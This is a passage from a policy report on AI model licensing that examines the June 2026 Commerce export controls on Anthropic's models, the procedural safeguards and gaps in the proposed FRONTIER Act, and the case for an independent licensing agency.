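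The objection is stronger for openly released models. American officials could keep an unapproved Chinese model off government computers and perhaps off American cloud platforms, but they could not stop people from downloading it. Licensing would then restrict American developers without stopping attackers from using unapproved models.

#### Officials could abuse the power

The export controls on Anthropic's models in June 2026 showed how much discretion officials already have. Commerce imposed them through a confidential letter to the company. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the letter treated remote access to a model as an export, although BIS had concluded in three advisory opinions since 2009 that remote access to cloud software was not one. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as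 China and Russia, but applied the restriction to foreigners everywhere.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* calls the legal basis for the controls novel and uncertain. An Anthropic customer sued on 23 June, but the government lifted the controls a week later, and no court is known to have ruled on them. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that other agencies had not reviewed the decision and did not need to, according to S&P Global (2026). Anthropic was already in a public dispute with the Pentagon. No published evidence shows that the dispute influenced Commerce, but the secrecy of the process makes it hard for the government to prove otherwise.

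Anthropic holds that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and based on technical facts. The FRONTIER Act would partly provide such a process. The Secretary would have to state reasons, notify Congress within three days and publish final orders, which a federal court could set aside. The Act would also be the only lawful way for federal officials to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk.

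These protections have gaps. The Secretary would not need the agreement of the department's AI security chief, and courts could hear only constitutional challenges to a provisional order during its 45 days. Forty-five days is a long time to keep a model off the market when its developer may replace it within months. Officials might also avoid these protections by citing a reason other than catastrophic risk. Commerce's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models, and a future Secretary could argue that such a letter was not based on catastrophic risk.

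An independent agency whose leaders serve fixed terms, closer to what Blumenthal and Hawley proposed, would be harder for a president to use against a company. It would also have to guard against favoritism. A company can challenge an unfair refusal in court, but the people at risk from an unfair approval may never learn that the agency saw a bad test result.
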